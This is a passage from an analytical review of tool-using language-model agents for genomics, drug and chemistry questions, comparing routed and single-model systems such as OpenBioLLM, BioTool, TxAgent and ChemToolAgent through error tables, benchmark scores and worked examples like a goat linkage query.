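| What went wrong | GeneTuring: GeneGPT | GeneTuring: OpenBioLLM | GeneHop: GeneGPT | GeneHop: OpenBioLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool, or no tool | 15 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong parameter value | 1 | 0 | 37 | 26 |
| Misread the reply or the question | 10 | 2 | 38 | 0 |
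| Reply did not contain the answer | 27 | 81 | 5 | 8 |
| Stopped too early | not counted | 0 | not counted | 2 |
| Other | 48 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 101 | 96 | 85 | 38 |

Wrong tool choices fell to one case in 600 questions. Routing to the wrong specialist, which in theory seemed the most worrying problem with coordinating agents, was therefore very rare here. But the router had only three agents to choose from, and the evaluator could send a question back for another try.

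On GeneHop, wrong parameter values fell from 37 to 26, but they now make up about two thirds of the 38 errors. Typical mistakes were using a wrong search term, choosing the Gene database instead of OMIM, and confusing `efetch` with `esummary`. Default values cannot prevent these errors. Chen and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a model to choose the parameters.

The changes behind the total differed widely between tasks. Wrong parameter values fell from 30 to 4 on the sequence alias task and stayed at seven on the disease task. On SNP gene function, they rose from none to 15, while GeneGPT's 29 misreadings disappeared. Part of this SNP shift is probably a difference in labelling. OpenBioLLM scored 0.85 on the 50 SNP questions with 15 errors, so all 15 of those answers must have earned half a mark. An answer that gets half the function right usually comes from a relevant record, and GeneGPT's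 half-right answers on this task counted as misreadings.

Most of the improvement on the sequence alias task also came from a newer model and a prompt that spelled out the steps, before routing was added. GeneGPT scored 0.35 by the figures Chen and colleagues use, the single 32B Qwen model with the improved prompt scored 0.75, and the routed version scored 0.85. There is no error count for the single Qwen model, so it is impossible to know how many wrong parameters the routing itself removed.

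On GeneTuring, 81 of the 96 errors are classed as missing information. For 17 questions about gene locations, the cause is probably a limit of NCBI's data, since GeneGPT failed on the same number for the same reason. Another 49 are questions about the position of a human DNA sequence. The system scored 0.46 on this task without any fully correct answers, so it must have found the right chromosome 46 times and given the wrong position. The cause is again the mismatch between genome versions. Chen and colleagues estimate that NCBI's tools can't answer 17% of these questions, or eight or nine out of 50. Most of the rest look like the result of a wrong parameter value, which the designers could have corrected by searching hg38 directly.

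### What else changed besides the routing

The comparison with 32B models throughout keeps the model fixed, but the two systems differ in more than routing. The routed system filled in structured fields with fixed defaults, while the single model wrote whole web addresses. Unlike the single model, the routed system could also search the web, had an evaluator that could trigger another lookup, and gave each of its models a shorter prompt. Chen and colleagues didn't remove these features one at a time, so their results can't separate their effects from the effect of routing.

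OpenBioLLM scored barely higher than the improved single model on GeneTuring, so the fixed defaults can't explain much of a gain there. They may matter more when the prompt is poor, since the single 32B model's score on gene locations fell from 0.70 to 0.14 with GeneGPT's shortened prompt.

Web search seems to have contributed little. Chen and colleagues found that it only partly filled the gaps in NCBI's data, and that searching Google for a DNA sequence returned almost nothing useful. Web search also carries a risk, because a system might find GeneTuring's questions and answers, which *Nano Bio-Agents (NBA)* points out are on public web pages, including GeneGPT's own code repository.

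The evaluator more likely explains the large gain on disease locations. If a model stops after finding the genes, the evaluator can detect that the question is still unanswered and request the missing lookup. But a single model could run the same check, so a fairer test would compare the routed system with one 32B model that has the structured fields, the web search and an instruction to check its results before answering.

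Qwen2.5-32B graded the answers on three tasks, giving each a full mark, half a mark or nothing. Chen and colleagues found that its grades matched human grades of GeneGPT's answers, but they don't report a check on Qwen's own answers. This is a limited problem because the large gains came on tasks scored by the share of correct items found. Only one of the three graded tasks, SNP gene function, belongs to GeneHop, and it is the one on which the all-32B system did worse.

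### Other routed genomics systems

NBA runs the same models with GeneGPT's prompt and with a pipeline that splits the task into steps. In the pipeline, a model first classifies the question into a known type, and the program fetches a fixed plan for that type. Coded functions then make the calls, and the model only extracts names or sequences from the question and facts from the replies. The model therefore has far fewer parameters to get wrong than in OpenBioLLM.

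With NBA, the small models Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Llama 3.1-8B scored 95.5% and 93.3%, whereas Chen and colleagues had got 0.32 from one and nothing useful from the other with GeneGPT's prompt. NBA's scores are somewhat inflated by comparison because its answer key was corrected to replace the disputed genome positions and drop 2% of the questions, but that can't account for a gap of 60 points. Even NBA failed with models below about 3B, as a 2B model scored 69% and a 1B model 39%.

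*Nano Bio-Agents (NBA)* provides limited evidence about coordination, for two reasons. It left GeneGPT's prompt untuned, and that prompt also did well with the largest commercial models. The second reason is that GeneTuring's questions follow nine templates. NBA has a mode that uses no language model, in which a program matches the question to a stored one and builds the call. Routing is easy with only nine templates, and it will get harder as a system takes on more kinds of question.

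GeneGenie also relies on fixed rules. It chooses which local database to search from keywords in the question, and runs BLAST on either the local human genome or NCBI's servers depending on the species mentioned. Abdelsalam and colleagues conclude that this orchestration matters more than the choice of model, since six models scored within a fairly narrow range with it and far lower without it. But the models without it also had no databases, so the experiment measures the value of having tools. The researchers did not test the parts separately because of the computation required.

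SeqSnap comes closest to being a single-model rival, though it runs on GPT-4o and GeneGenie's best results come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the comparison published by Abdelsalam and colleagues, each system scored higher on seven of the 16 tasks, and they tied on two. GeneGenie's largest leads came where it had a suitable tool or database and SeqSnap apparently didn't. For example, it scored 0.99 to SeqSnap's 0.11 on translating DNA into protein because it used a standard program.

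The same difficulty applies to GenomAgent. It scored 0.93, against 0.78 for the single GPT-4o-mini that Abedini and colleagues tested, but about 63% of that gain came from the two tasks that start from a DNA sequence, and the team's new scoring rules affected both. On the disease task, where a single model might be expected to struggle, both systems scored 0.76.

Sokolova, Kosenkov and colleagues (2025), in *An Evidence-Grounded Research Assistant for Functional Genomics and Drug Target Assessment*, tested Alvessa, a system that recognises the genes and variants in a question and sends the question to a catalogue of tools that the team wrote and checked in advance. On their own benchmark of 720 multiple-choice questions, Alvessa scored 0.964, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.537 from memory and 0.524 with web search. This again mostly shows that using databases works better than relying on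 memory.

Their comparison with Biomni is more useful, because Biomni also has access to biological databases and writes its own code to query them. Alvessa scored 0.986 against Biomni's 0.806 on 72 of the team's own questions, but the two scored about the same on 89 questions from an independent benchmark, at 0.798 and 0.787. Sokolova and colleagues note that some of the difference may come from which databases each system covers, and a benchmark written by Alvessa's makers would naturally suit Alvessa's tools. Alvessa's prepared tools were also faster, taking 37 seconds per question on the team's benchmark against Biomni's 163.

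### Holding the tools constant

In *Dingent*, Kong, Bei and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing routing alone. Their system, Dingent, passes questions between assistants that each handle one database. They compared it with a single assistant that had the same model (gpt-5.6-luna), data and two query tools. The 55 questions covered a dog genetics database and a biomarker database, and each system answered every question three times. Two reviewers scored the 330 answers without knowing which system had produced them.

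The single assistant gave fully correct answers in 63.0% of attempts and Dingent in 60.0%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13.9 points in the single assistant's favour to 8.5 points in Dingent's, so the study doesn't show that either is better. Dingent used about 75% more tokens and was slightly slower.

Each run could make at most four model calls and three tool calls, and passing a question to another assistant counted as a tool call, so coordination used up part of Dingent's allowance. Dingent exceeded a limit in 18 attempts and the single assistant in two, and Kong and colleagues scored all of these as incorrect. However, the single assistant's program enforced the limits as it ran, while Dingent's checked them only at the end. Among the attempts that finished within the limits, Dingent was fully correct in 67% and the single assistant in 64%, though leaving out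 the failures probably removes harder questions from Dingent's total.

The test also made it hard for routing to outperform a single model. With only two tools, a single model has little documentation to mix up, and Kong and colleagues didn't score any questions that needed both databases. Specialised agents should help most when there are many tools with conflicting rules.

Research outside biology gives some reason to doubt even that. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single and multi-agent systems with identical prompts, tools and computing budgets. Coordination overhead hurt performance on tasks with many tools, such as business workflows with 16, because splitting a fixed budget leaves each agent too few tokens for complicated tool use. Extra agents also tended to lower scores on tasks where a single agent already scored above about 45%. According to *PACE*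 (2026), a later study of multi-agent systems, the published version of the scaling paper covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for multi-step questions. With equal reasoning budgets, single agents matched or beat five multi-agent designs, unless something impaired the model's ability to use the text in its prompt. That exception may apply to genomics, where a single model has to find one value in thousands of tokens of raw database output. If so, it would help explain why routing works well with small models, which handle long database output poorly.

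OpenBioLLM's results fit the 45% threshold fairly well. The single 32B model was far below the threshold only on disease locations, where routing added 52 points. Routing changed almost nothing on GeneTuring, where the single model already scored 0.838, and lowered the score on SNP gene function, where the single model scored 0.87. The sequence alias task is an exception, because routing raised the score from 0.75 to 0.91. A stronger general model would start above the threshold on more of these tasks, leaving less room for a router to improve the results. The strong results of GeneGPT's prompt on large commercial models also suggest this.

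## BioTool: a small trained model that writes calls for a larger one

Wrong parameter values caused about two thirds of OpenBioLLM's remaining errors on multi-step questions, and Chen and colleagues suggested fine-tuning a model to choose the parameters. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *BioTool*, training small open models on thousands of questions, each paired with a database call that answers it. They had the best one write calls for GPT-5.1, a much larger OpenAI model, which wrote the answers.

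The small model is a specialised tool, since it only turns questions into calls. The system has no router, so every question goes to the small model unchanged, and GPT-5.1 then receives the question, the call and the reply. No detail of the question can get lost between the models, but GPT-5.1 can't trigger a second call if the first reply is unhelpful.

### Questions made from calls

Gao and colleagues generated the calls first, then derived the questions from them. They chose 34 tools from NCBI, UniProt and Ensembl, with a total of 124 endpoints (addresses that each serve one kind of request). Only five endpoints belong to NCBI, but they account for roughly a third of the data. The team identified the parameters that carry biological identifiers, such as gene symbols and species numbers, and sampled many combinations of values from the official documentation. A program ran every call and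 discarded those that failed, timed out or returned nothing. Further filters removed calls that were too similar to one another.

OpenAI's o3 model then read each call, its documentation and its reply, and wrote two questions that the call would answer, one broad and one more specific. Its instructions were to copy gene symbols, rs numbers and coordinates exactly, but to put technical settings into ordinary language, such as "strong linkage" for `d_prime=0.8`. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, checked that the reply contained at least one fact relevant to the question. Finally, people with at least college-level training in bioinformatics removed poor questions and corrected the wording of others. This left 7,040 pairs of questions and calls, of which 1,408 formed the test set.

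Every question therefore has an answer in the database, unlike in GeneTuring, where 17 of GeneGPT's errors concerned genes that NCBI did not list. But the method also makes the questions unrealistically simple. Each one needs a single call, and the correct call never comes back empty, so a model can't learn from BioTool what to do when a search finds nothing. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026), on a standard for exchanging patient records, warns that one malformed search parameter can return empty results without an error. A model trained only on successful searches may take such a result to mean that the patient has no matching record.

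Working backwards also leaves out of the question information that the reference call depends on. One question in the data asks for concise definitions of the major severe immunodeficiency disorders. The reference call searches UniProt's list of human diseases, requests only the definitions and sorts them by identifier in ascending order. The question doesn't mention a sort order, so a model could match it only by luck or by learning patterns in the data.

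### How BioTool scores a call

The main measure, the BioTool score, compares the text the model's call retrieves with the text the reference call retrieves. MedCPT, a model built for searching biomedical literature, converts each text into a list of numbers, and the similarity of the two lists gives a mark of up to 1. A failed call gets zero. The reported score is the average mark multiplied by 100.

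Call success is the share of calls with a similarity above zero, meaning they ran and returned something. Exact match is the share with a similarity of 1, meaning the reply matched the reference reply exactly.

Exact match is a harsh test because it compares replies. A call fails if it returns the right records in a different order, and a correct call might fail if the database has changed since the team recorded the reference reply.

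The BioTool score errs in the other direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest commercial model in the test, matched the reference exactly on only 6.5% of questions, but its other successful calls had an average similarity of about 0.90. This figure is hard to interpret because Gao and colleagues don't report how similar the replies for two unrelated records would be. A mouse gene's record probably looks very much like that of its human counterpart, so a general similarity measure may barely distinguish the two.

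### Scores with and without training

The commercial models learned the task from their prompts, while four open models with 4B to 8B parameters were tested before and after fine-tuning. The smallest, Qwen3-4B, performed best after fine-tuning. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Model | BioTool score | Call success (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55.4 | 64.4 | 3.5 |
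| GPT-5.1-Codex | 56.3 | 64.7 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.2 | 86.2 | 7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.4 | 89.4 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained on BioTool | 63.1 | 73.3 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 93.6 | 97.8 | 42.4 |

The tuned model beat Claude by 12 points, about two thirds of that because more of its calls ran. The other tuned models scored between 86.1 and 91.2, so all four beat every commercial model.

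GPT-5.1 did worse than an untrained 4B model, which is odd for a general model of its size. The main reason was its failed calls to NCBI, which made up nearly four fifths of its failures. Its calls succeeded 97.9% of the time on UniProt and 79.4% on Ensembl, but only 16.6% on NCBI. GPT-5.1 probably didn't lack the necessary knowledge, since the older GPT-4o answered SNP questions perfectly through NCBI's databases in the test by Shang and colleagues. It seems more likely that GPT-5.1 repeatedly made the same mistake when filling in the test's call format.

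The prompt may have contributed. Gao and colleagues publish the prompts they used to write questions and answers, but not the one they gave the commercial models for writing calls. GeneGPT's scores depended heavily on which demonstrations its prompt included, so a few good NCBI examples might have helped GPT-5.1 a lot.

Results from smaller training sets support the same conclusion. When trained on a tenth of the data, about 560 questions, Qwen3-4B achieved 86% of the gain in call success that it got from the full set and 76% of the gain in BioTool score, but only 48% of the gain in exact match. The model apparently needed just a few examples per endpoint to learn how to write calls that run. Most of the remaining data taught it to match the reference more closely, which includes learning settings that the questions don't mention.

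### Errors in the calls that failed

Gao and colleagues sorted the parameter errors into missing parameters, extra parameters and wrong values. One call can contain all three, so the percentages overlap. The table gives each as a share of all test questions. The last two columns are calculated from the success and exact match rates.

| Model | Missing | Extra | Wrong value | All failed calls | Ran, but reply differed from the reference |
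|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5.0 | 34.9 | 28.9 | 35.6 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.8 | 8.2 | 10.9 | 13.8 | 79.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained on BioTool | 6.1 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 55.4 |

Almost every failed GPT-5.1 call contained a parameter that the reference call lacked, which again suggests one repeated habit. NCBI's server generally ignores parameters it doesn't recognise, so the extra ones may not have caused the failures themselves. The test program may have rejected them, or the wrong values that often came with them may have caused the failures.

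Training Qwen3-4B reduced wrong values in failed calls from 8.2% of questions to 1.6%. But the three error columns cover only calls that failed, which are the least dangerous kind. Each commercial model had a larger share of calls that ran and returned something different from the reference. Many of those replies were probably adequate, but the table doesn't separate them from replies about the wrong thing.

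Some of the errors that Gao and colleagues describe would not always stop a call. One is choosing the BLAST program `blastp` instead of `tblastn`. Both take a protein sequence, but `blastp` compares it with known proteins, while `tblastn` compares it with DNA translated into protein. A biologist might use `tblastn` to find an uncatalogued gene in a newly sequenced genome. If a model chooses `blastp` with a DNA database, the search should fail because there are no proteins to search. If it chooses `blastp` with a protein database, the search will run and return known proteins but not the uncatalogued gene, and the biologist may conclude that the gene doesn't exist.

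Leaving out the species has a similar effect. Gao and colleagues describe a call to Ensembl for related genes in other animals that omits the species and returns data for an unintended organism. Fixed defaults like OpenBioLLM's can't prevent either error.

### The goat question

One test question is which pairs of variants in a 50,000-letter stretch of DNA on chromosome 29 show strong linkage in the NextGen goat population. The three calls that Gao and colleagues print for it all use the same Ensembl endpoint and region.

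| Parameter | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tuned Qwen3-4B | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| `species` | `goat` | `capra_hircus` | `capra_hircus` |
| `population_name` | `NextGen` | `NextGen:All` | `NextGen:All` |
| Filter | none | `d_prime=0.8` | `r2=0.5` |
| Result | error: no internal name for "goat" | list of variant pairs | list of variant pairs |

Claude's mistake was understandable, because Ensembl's documentation says that `species` accepts a name or an alias and gives "human" as an example. But the server doesn't recognise "goat". The tuned model had learned to use the Latin name and to include ":All" in the full name of the population.

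BioTool allows only one attempt, though, and the error message Claude received identified the mistake exactly. An agent that could try again would probably switch to the Latin name. It could then get the population's name from another request, which lists every population with linkage data for a species and appears to be among BioTool's 124 endpoints. The tuned model's advantage on this question is therefore that it gets the names right the first time, which saves a couple of calls but may not change the final answer.

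The tuned model's own call has a subtler problem, because its filter differs from the reference. Linkage disequilibrium, which the question calls linkage, is a correlation between the versions of two variants that people or animals carry. Suppose one position can have version A or a, and another B or b. If the two are unrelated, the proportion of chromosomes with both A and B should equal the proportion with A times the proportion with B. The difference between the real proportion and this expected one is called D:

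D = p(AB) − p(A) × p(B)

D′ (written `d_prime` in the call) divides D by the largest value it could have, given how common A and B are. Eberle, Rieder and colleagues (2006), in *Allele Frequency Matching Between SNPs Reveals an Excess of Linkage Disequilibrium*, explain that D′ reaches 1 when at most three of the four possible combinations (AB, Ab, aB and ab) occur. This means that there is no evidence that chromosomes have ever exchanged DNA between the two positions. The other measure, r², is the squared correlation between them:

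r² = D² / [p(A) × (1 − p(A)) × p(B) × (1 − p(B))]

It reaches 1 only if each version of one variant always occurs with the same version of the other. Two invented pairs of variants, each measured on 100 chromosomes, show how much the measures can differ.

| | Rare A, common B | Both common |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 5 | 44 |
| Ab | 0 | 6 |
| aB | 45 | 6 |
| ab | 50 | 44 |
| D′ | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| r² | 0.05 | 0.58 |
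| Passes `d_prime=0.8` | yes | no |
| Passes `r2=0.5` | no | yes |

In the first pair, A never occurs without B, so D′ has its maximum value. But only 5 of the 50 chromosomes with B also have A, so B is a poor predictor of A, and r² is close to zero. In the second pair, A and B usually, but not always, occur together. The tuned model's filter would return only the first pair, while the reference filter would return only the second. In real data the two lists would often overlap, but neither contains the other.

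The better filter depends on what the geneticist wants to know. Qanbari (2020) reports in *On the Extent of Linkage Disequilibrium in the Genome of Farm Animals* that researchers often prefer r² for association studies, in which an easily measured variant stands in for the one that affects a trait. A study of Angora goats, *Genetic Diversity and Population Structure*, focused on r² because D′ is sensitive to rare variants and too high in small samples. Eberle and colleagues found that in human data from 46 to 48 chromosomes, D′ averaged more than 0.5 even between unlinked variants if both were fairly rare. D′ is still useful for studying how often chromosomes have exchanged DNA in the past.

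The question doesn't specify a measure, so no model could have inferred `r2=0.5` from it. The reference call contained that information, but o3 dropped it when turning the call into ordinary language. The tuned model chose `d_prime=0.8`, which the instructions to o3 translate as "strong linkage", and it probably learned the association from its training questions. The choice is a reasonable guess, but it comes from a convention in the dataset rather than from facts about goats.

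A good response would state which measure it used, or leave out the filter and report the values, since Ensembl returns all pairs if the call sets neither threshold. But GPT-5.1 is prompted to write the answer as if it already knew the facts, which makes it less likely to mention the filter. A user would receive a list of "strongly linked" variants without learning that another common definition gives a different list. BioTool counts this call as a success, and its score is probably high, because both replies are lists of goat variants from the same region.

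### Endpoints that training did not cover

The 4B model's large lead shrank when Gao and colleagues split the questions by endpoint, so that the test used only endpoints absent from the training data.

| Model | BioTool score | Call success (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.5 | 88.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 83.5 | 94.7 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 84.1 | 93.0 | 25.7 |

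The tuned model led GPT-5.1-Codex by only 0.6 points, and fewer of its calls ran. Its score fell by almost ten points from the original test, while GPT-5.1-Codex's rose by 27. GPT-5.1-Codex had no BioTool training for either test, so the new questions must have been much easier for it, perhaps because few of them involved NCBI.

This comparison omits Claude and Gemini, which had beaten the OpenAI models by more than 20 points on the original questions. If either had kept even a small part of that lead, it would have beaten the tuned model. The results therefore support training a small model for a fixed set of endpoints, but give little reason to expect it to outperform a good general model on new endpoints.

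The tuned model's exact match rate stayed well above those of the commercial models, at 25.7%, perhaps because the tuned model had learned the data's usual settings. It could also have learned more useful skills, such as requesting only the fields that a question needs, and the three measures can't distinguish between these explanations.

The original test may also be easier than it looks. Each call produced up to two questions, and Gao and colleagues say only that the split into training and test sets was random. If questions that shared a call were not kept together, the tuned model saw some of the test's reference calls during training. The paper gives the number of distinct calls as 3,829 in one place and 6,391 in another. With the lower figure, about nine in ten questions would share a call with another, and nearly three quarters of the test questions would share one with a training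 question. With the higher figure, the overlap could be much smaller.

### Answers written with the tuned model's calls

In the last experiment, two people with college-level training in bioinformatics compared pairs of answers to all 1,408 test questions. GPT-5.1 wrote one answer without tools and the other using the result of a database call. The tuned 4B model wrote the call in one comparison, and the other comparison used the reference call.

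| Judgement | Tuned model's call (%) | Reference call (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with the database reply was better | 75.3 | 90.3 |
| Answer without tools was better | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| Both good | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Both bad | 11.2 | 3.3 |
| Win rate, counting ties as half a win | 84.5 | 94.2 |

An 84.5% win rate shows that database access makes answers more useful, but it overstates the reduction in fabrication. The prompt for GPT-5.1 without tools instructed it to give the best plausible answer and avoid phrases such as "I don't know" when a question asked for record-level details it could not know. When the same model had a database reply, its instructions were not to invent such facts. Part of the difference in invented values must therefore come from the instructions. A model free to admit ignorance would probably still have lost most comparisons, since the judges preferred informative answers,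 but it would have misled fewer readers.

A more relevant comparison for the tuned model would have been GPT-5.1 writing its own calls, or Claude writing calls for GPT-5.1. Gao and colleagues compared these models only on the quality of their calls, so the experiment doesn't establish that a general model with a specialised caller gives better answers than a general model that calls the databases itself.

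The difference between the two columns is more informative about parameters. GPT-5.1 won outright on 90.3% of questions with the reference calls and 75.3% with the tuned model's calls. Only 2.2% of the tuned model's calls failed, so failures can't explain most of this 15-point gap. The rest presumably came from calls that ran but retrieved something less useful, which would mean that silent errors lowered the win rate considerably more than visible ones. However, the reference calls had an advantage because o3 wrote the questions to fit their replies.

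### TxAgent: one trained model that reasons and calls

BioTool's small model writes one call and doesn't receive the reply. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TxAgent*, fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, to answer questions about drugs and treatments through repeated tool calls. The resulting model, TxAgent, reasons about the question, calls a tool and uses the reply to decide whether it needs another call. It can use 211 tools from a collection called ToolUniverse, most of which query sources such as the US Food and Drug Administration's drug labels. A separate retrieval model suggests suitable tools at each step, so the prompt never has to contain the documentation for all 211.

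The training data was much larger than BioTool's because it had to cover whole chains of reasoning. It includes 85,340 worked solutions with 281,695 tool calls, all generated by other language models. One model had the correct answer and gave hints to another that was solving the question. A final check removed solutions with hallucinations or faulty calls.

The main test has 3,168 questions about drugs approved in 2024, which Gao, Zhu and colleagues left out of the training data. TxAgent answered 93.8% correctly when given the multiple-choice options. GPT-4o, which had no tools, scored 76.4%.

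ToolACE and WattTool are a closer comparison because they were also fine-tuned from Llama 3.1-8B, but for general tool use, and could call all of TxAgent's tools. They scored about 31% and 35%. Most of this shortfall came from questions they never validly answered, which were 63% of the total for ToolACE and 59% for WattTool. They often repeated their first call until they ran out of attempts. When they did answer, they were right about 85% of the time, though these were presumably the easier questions. Training on the biomedical tools and on whole solutions therefore seems to have helped TxAgent mainly by teaching it to search for the right tool and to keep going after an unhelpful reply.

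In one example, TxAgent had to determine whether the drug Duvyzat was suitable for a child with muscular dystrophy. Its first tool returned nothing relevant, so the model searched for another tool and found that the drug is approved for children over six. BioTool's caller cannot recover in this way.

TxAgent is much less reliable when the question doesn't name the drug. Gao, Zhu and colleagues rewrote 626 questions with a description in place of the name and required the model to identify the drug as well as choose the right answer. TxAgent identified the drug in 60.1% of cases and got 56.5% of the questions fully right, only 8.3 points more than GPT-4o without tools. The hard part was therefore choosing which record to open, as it was for GeneGPT when a question gave a DNA sequence instead of a gene name. BioTool largely avoids this difficulty because its question writer is told to include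 the identifiers.

Another experiment showed that a model trained to write good calls still gives worse answers when the replies are false. Gao, Zhu and colleagues replaced TxAgent's real tools with a language model that received a description of each tool and made up its output. When GPT-4o invented the replies, TxAgent's score fell from 93.8% to 72.7%, slightly below what GPT-4o achieved from memory. When Llama 3.1-8B invented them, it fell to 68.7%.

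Real replies can also mislead a model. For a patient with high blood pressure and a heart condition called second-degree AV block, TxAgent retrieved ten blood pressure drugs. It then searched drug labels for contraindications with the term "AV block", removed the two drugs that matched and recommended from the rest. This works only if every relevant label uses wording that matches the search. If a label warned against use in patients with "heart block" instead, the search might miss it. The call would run without an error, but because its parameter value was slightly too narrow, the model would treat a dangerous drug as safe.

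### Larger and newer general models

Using a larger model is another way to reduce wrong parameters. *CASCADE* (2026), which describes a system for predicting the effects of disturbing a gene, tested two general models on 35 questions by comparing their parameters with the expected ones. Llama 3.1-8B made eight errors when choosing the gene network to search, omitting the parameter five times and giving a wrong value three times. Qwen2.5-72B made no such errors, without special training. But it never filled in an optional parameter that one of the developers' fixes needed to work, while Llama filled it in for 23 of the 35 calls. Parameters that matter for correctness should probably be required.

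BioTool tested commercial models from late 2025, and general models have improved since. It also tested them with a single call, which may understate what they can do. *BioMedArena* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a set of biomedical tools and tested it on BixBench, a benchmark that requires analysing real biological data. The model scored 17.1% without tools, 28.3% with one round of tool use, and 34.1% when it could alternate between reasoning and calls. The last setup also helped the model plan and summarise long replies, so not all of the improvement came from the extra calls.

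Later general models do much better on the same benchmark. In *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), agents built on GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.2 answered about 73% of BixBench's 205 questions correctly, and GPT Rosalind answered about 75%. The two studies differ in setup, so newer models don't account for the whole increase. Bioinfoysis, a system designed for bioinformatics, scored 82.4%, about seven points above the next best system, so specialisation still helped. These scores measure final answers to data analysis questions, not how often the newer models would write "goat" where Ensembl expects `capra_hircus`. But a model that can analyse a dataset over many steps should be able to read the error message and try again.

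## ChemToolAgent: chemistry tools that help on some tasks and hurt on others

Tools helped in almost every comparison so far because the questions were about recorded facts that models rarely remember. Chemists also ask questions that no database answers, such as what a new reaction will produce, and questions that a general model may be able to answer without tools, such as exam problems. In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) tested two general models on both kinds of question, with and without chemistry tools. The tools helped greatly with specialised tasks but lowered most scores on exam questions.

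ChemToolAgent extends ChemCrow, an earlier agent that gave GPT-4 18 expert-designed tools, from web search to a predictor of chemical reactions. ChemCrow's makers tested it on only 14 tasks, mostly about how to make a compound. Yu and colleagues, who built ChemToolAgent, found that some of ChemCrow's tools had stopped working and that its web search cut off long results, often losing critical information. Abedini and colleagues found the same kind of silent failure in GeneGPT's code. ChemToolAgent improves six tools and adds 16 new ones, for a total of 29. These include a search of PubChem (a public database of chemical compounds), a tool for running Python code, converters between chemical notations, and neural networks that predict properties such as toxicity.

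A single general model, either GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, coordinates all of this. It follows a pattern called ReAct, in which it writes out its reasoning, calls one tool, reads the result and repeats until it can answer.

### Molecules as text

Many of these tools take molecules in SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule as a line of text. SMILES usually omits hydrogen, so ethanol is `CCO`, two carbon atoms followed by an oxygen. Acetonitrile is `CC#N`, where `#` stands for a triple bond, and dimethyl sulfoxide is `CS(=O)C`, where the parentheses enclose a branch. Matching digits mark the atoms that join to close a ring, and `@` signs distinguish mirror-image forms.

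SMILES is convenient for language models because it is short text, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, call it fragile for tasks that depend on exact structure. One molecule can have several valid strings. For example, `CCO` and `OCC` both describe ethanol. The chemistry program RDKit can't read a string with an unmatched ring digit or bracket, so calculations that need the string can't start. But if a model writes `COC` instead of `CCO`, the string is valid and describes dimethyl ether, a gas made of the same atoms as ethanol. Every later tool will then return results for the wrong molecule, without an error.

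When Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to convert systematic (IUPAC) chemical names into SMILES strings without tools, 66% of the strings were valid but none represented the right molecule.

### Scores with and without tools

The specialised tasks came from SMolInstruct, which has 14 types of task on molecules and reactions, with 50 questions for each. The exam questions came from three benchmarks: 70 high school and college questions from MMLU, 223 college calculations from SciBench and 93 graduate questions from GPQA. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

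| Task | GPT-4o alone | ChemCrow with GPT-4o | ChemToolAgent with GPT-4o | Claude alone | ChemToolAgent with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES to IUPAC name | 0 | 2 | 70 | 2 | 70 |
| IUPAC name to SMILES | 0 | 10 | 64 | 10 | 68 |
| Product of a reaction | 12 | 72 | 78 | 22 | 80 |
| Starting materials for a product | 0 | 8 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| Whether a drug has a side effect | 44 | 36 | 70 | 62 | 68 |
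| MMLU chemistry | 80.5 | 43.3 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| SciBench chemistry | 60.7 | 52.5 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| GPQA chemistry | 40.5 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

On the specialised tasks in the table, the two versions of ChemToolAgent scored within four points of each other, even where Claude alone scored well above GPT-4o alone. The tools, rather than the general model, seem to have determined the score.

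On the exam questions, ChemToolAgent did worse than the same model without tools in five of six comparisons. The exception was Claude on SciBench, where the agent often used Python for the calculations. The drop from 80.5% to 71.0% on MMLU is six or seven questions out of 70, averaged over three runs. The drop on ordinary exam questions would probably be smaller, because Yu and colleagues had left out questions that every model answered correctly in early tests.

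### Errors made by the tools

A chemistry expert, helped by two PhD students, analysed the errors of the GPT-4o version on SMolInstruct and MMLU. Of 102 errors on the specialised tasks, more than 99% came from tools that returned wrong results or disagreed with each other. GPT-4o almost always picked the right tool and gave it the right input. GeneGPT and OpenBioLLM did much worse at this on multi-step questions, but the specialised tasks made it easier to choose the tool and input, because most of them have a dedicated tool and the question supplies the molecule.

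Many of ChemToolAgent's tools are neural networks that predict an answer instead of looking it up, and their predictions are sometimes wrong. Its scores closely follow those of the best specialised models used alone, which are similar to its tools.

| Task | Specialised model alone | ChemToolAgent with GPT-4o | ChemToolAgent with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of a reaction | 78 | 78 | 80 |
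| Starting materials for a product | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Whether a drug has a side effect | 70 | 70 | 68 |
| Whether a compound inhibits HIV | 94 | 94 | 92 |
| SMILES to IUPAC name | 54 | 70 | 70 |
| Whether a compound is toxic | 90 | 82 | 58 |

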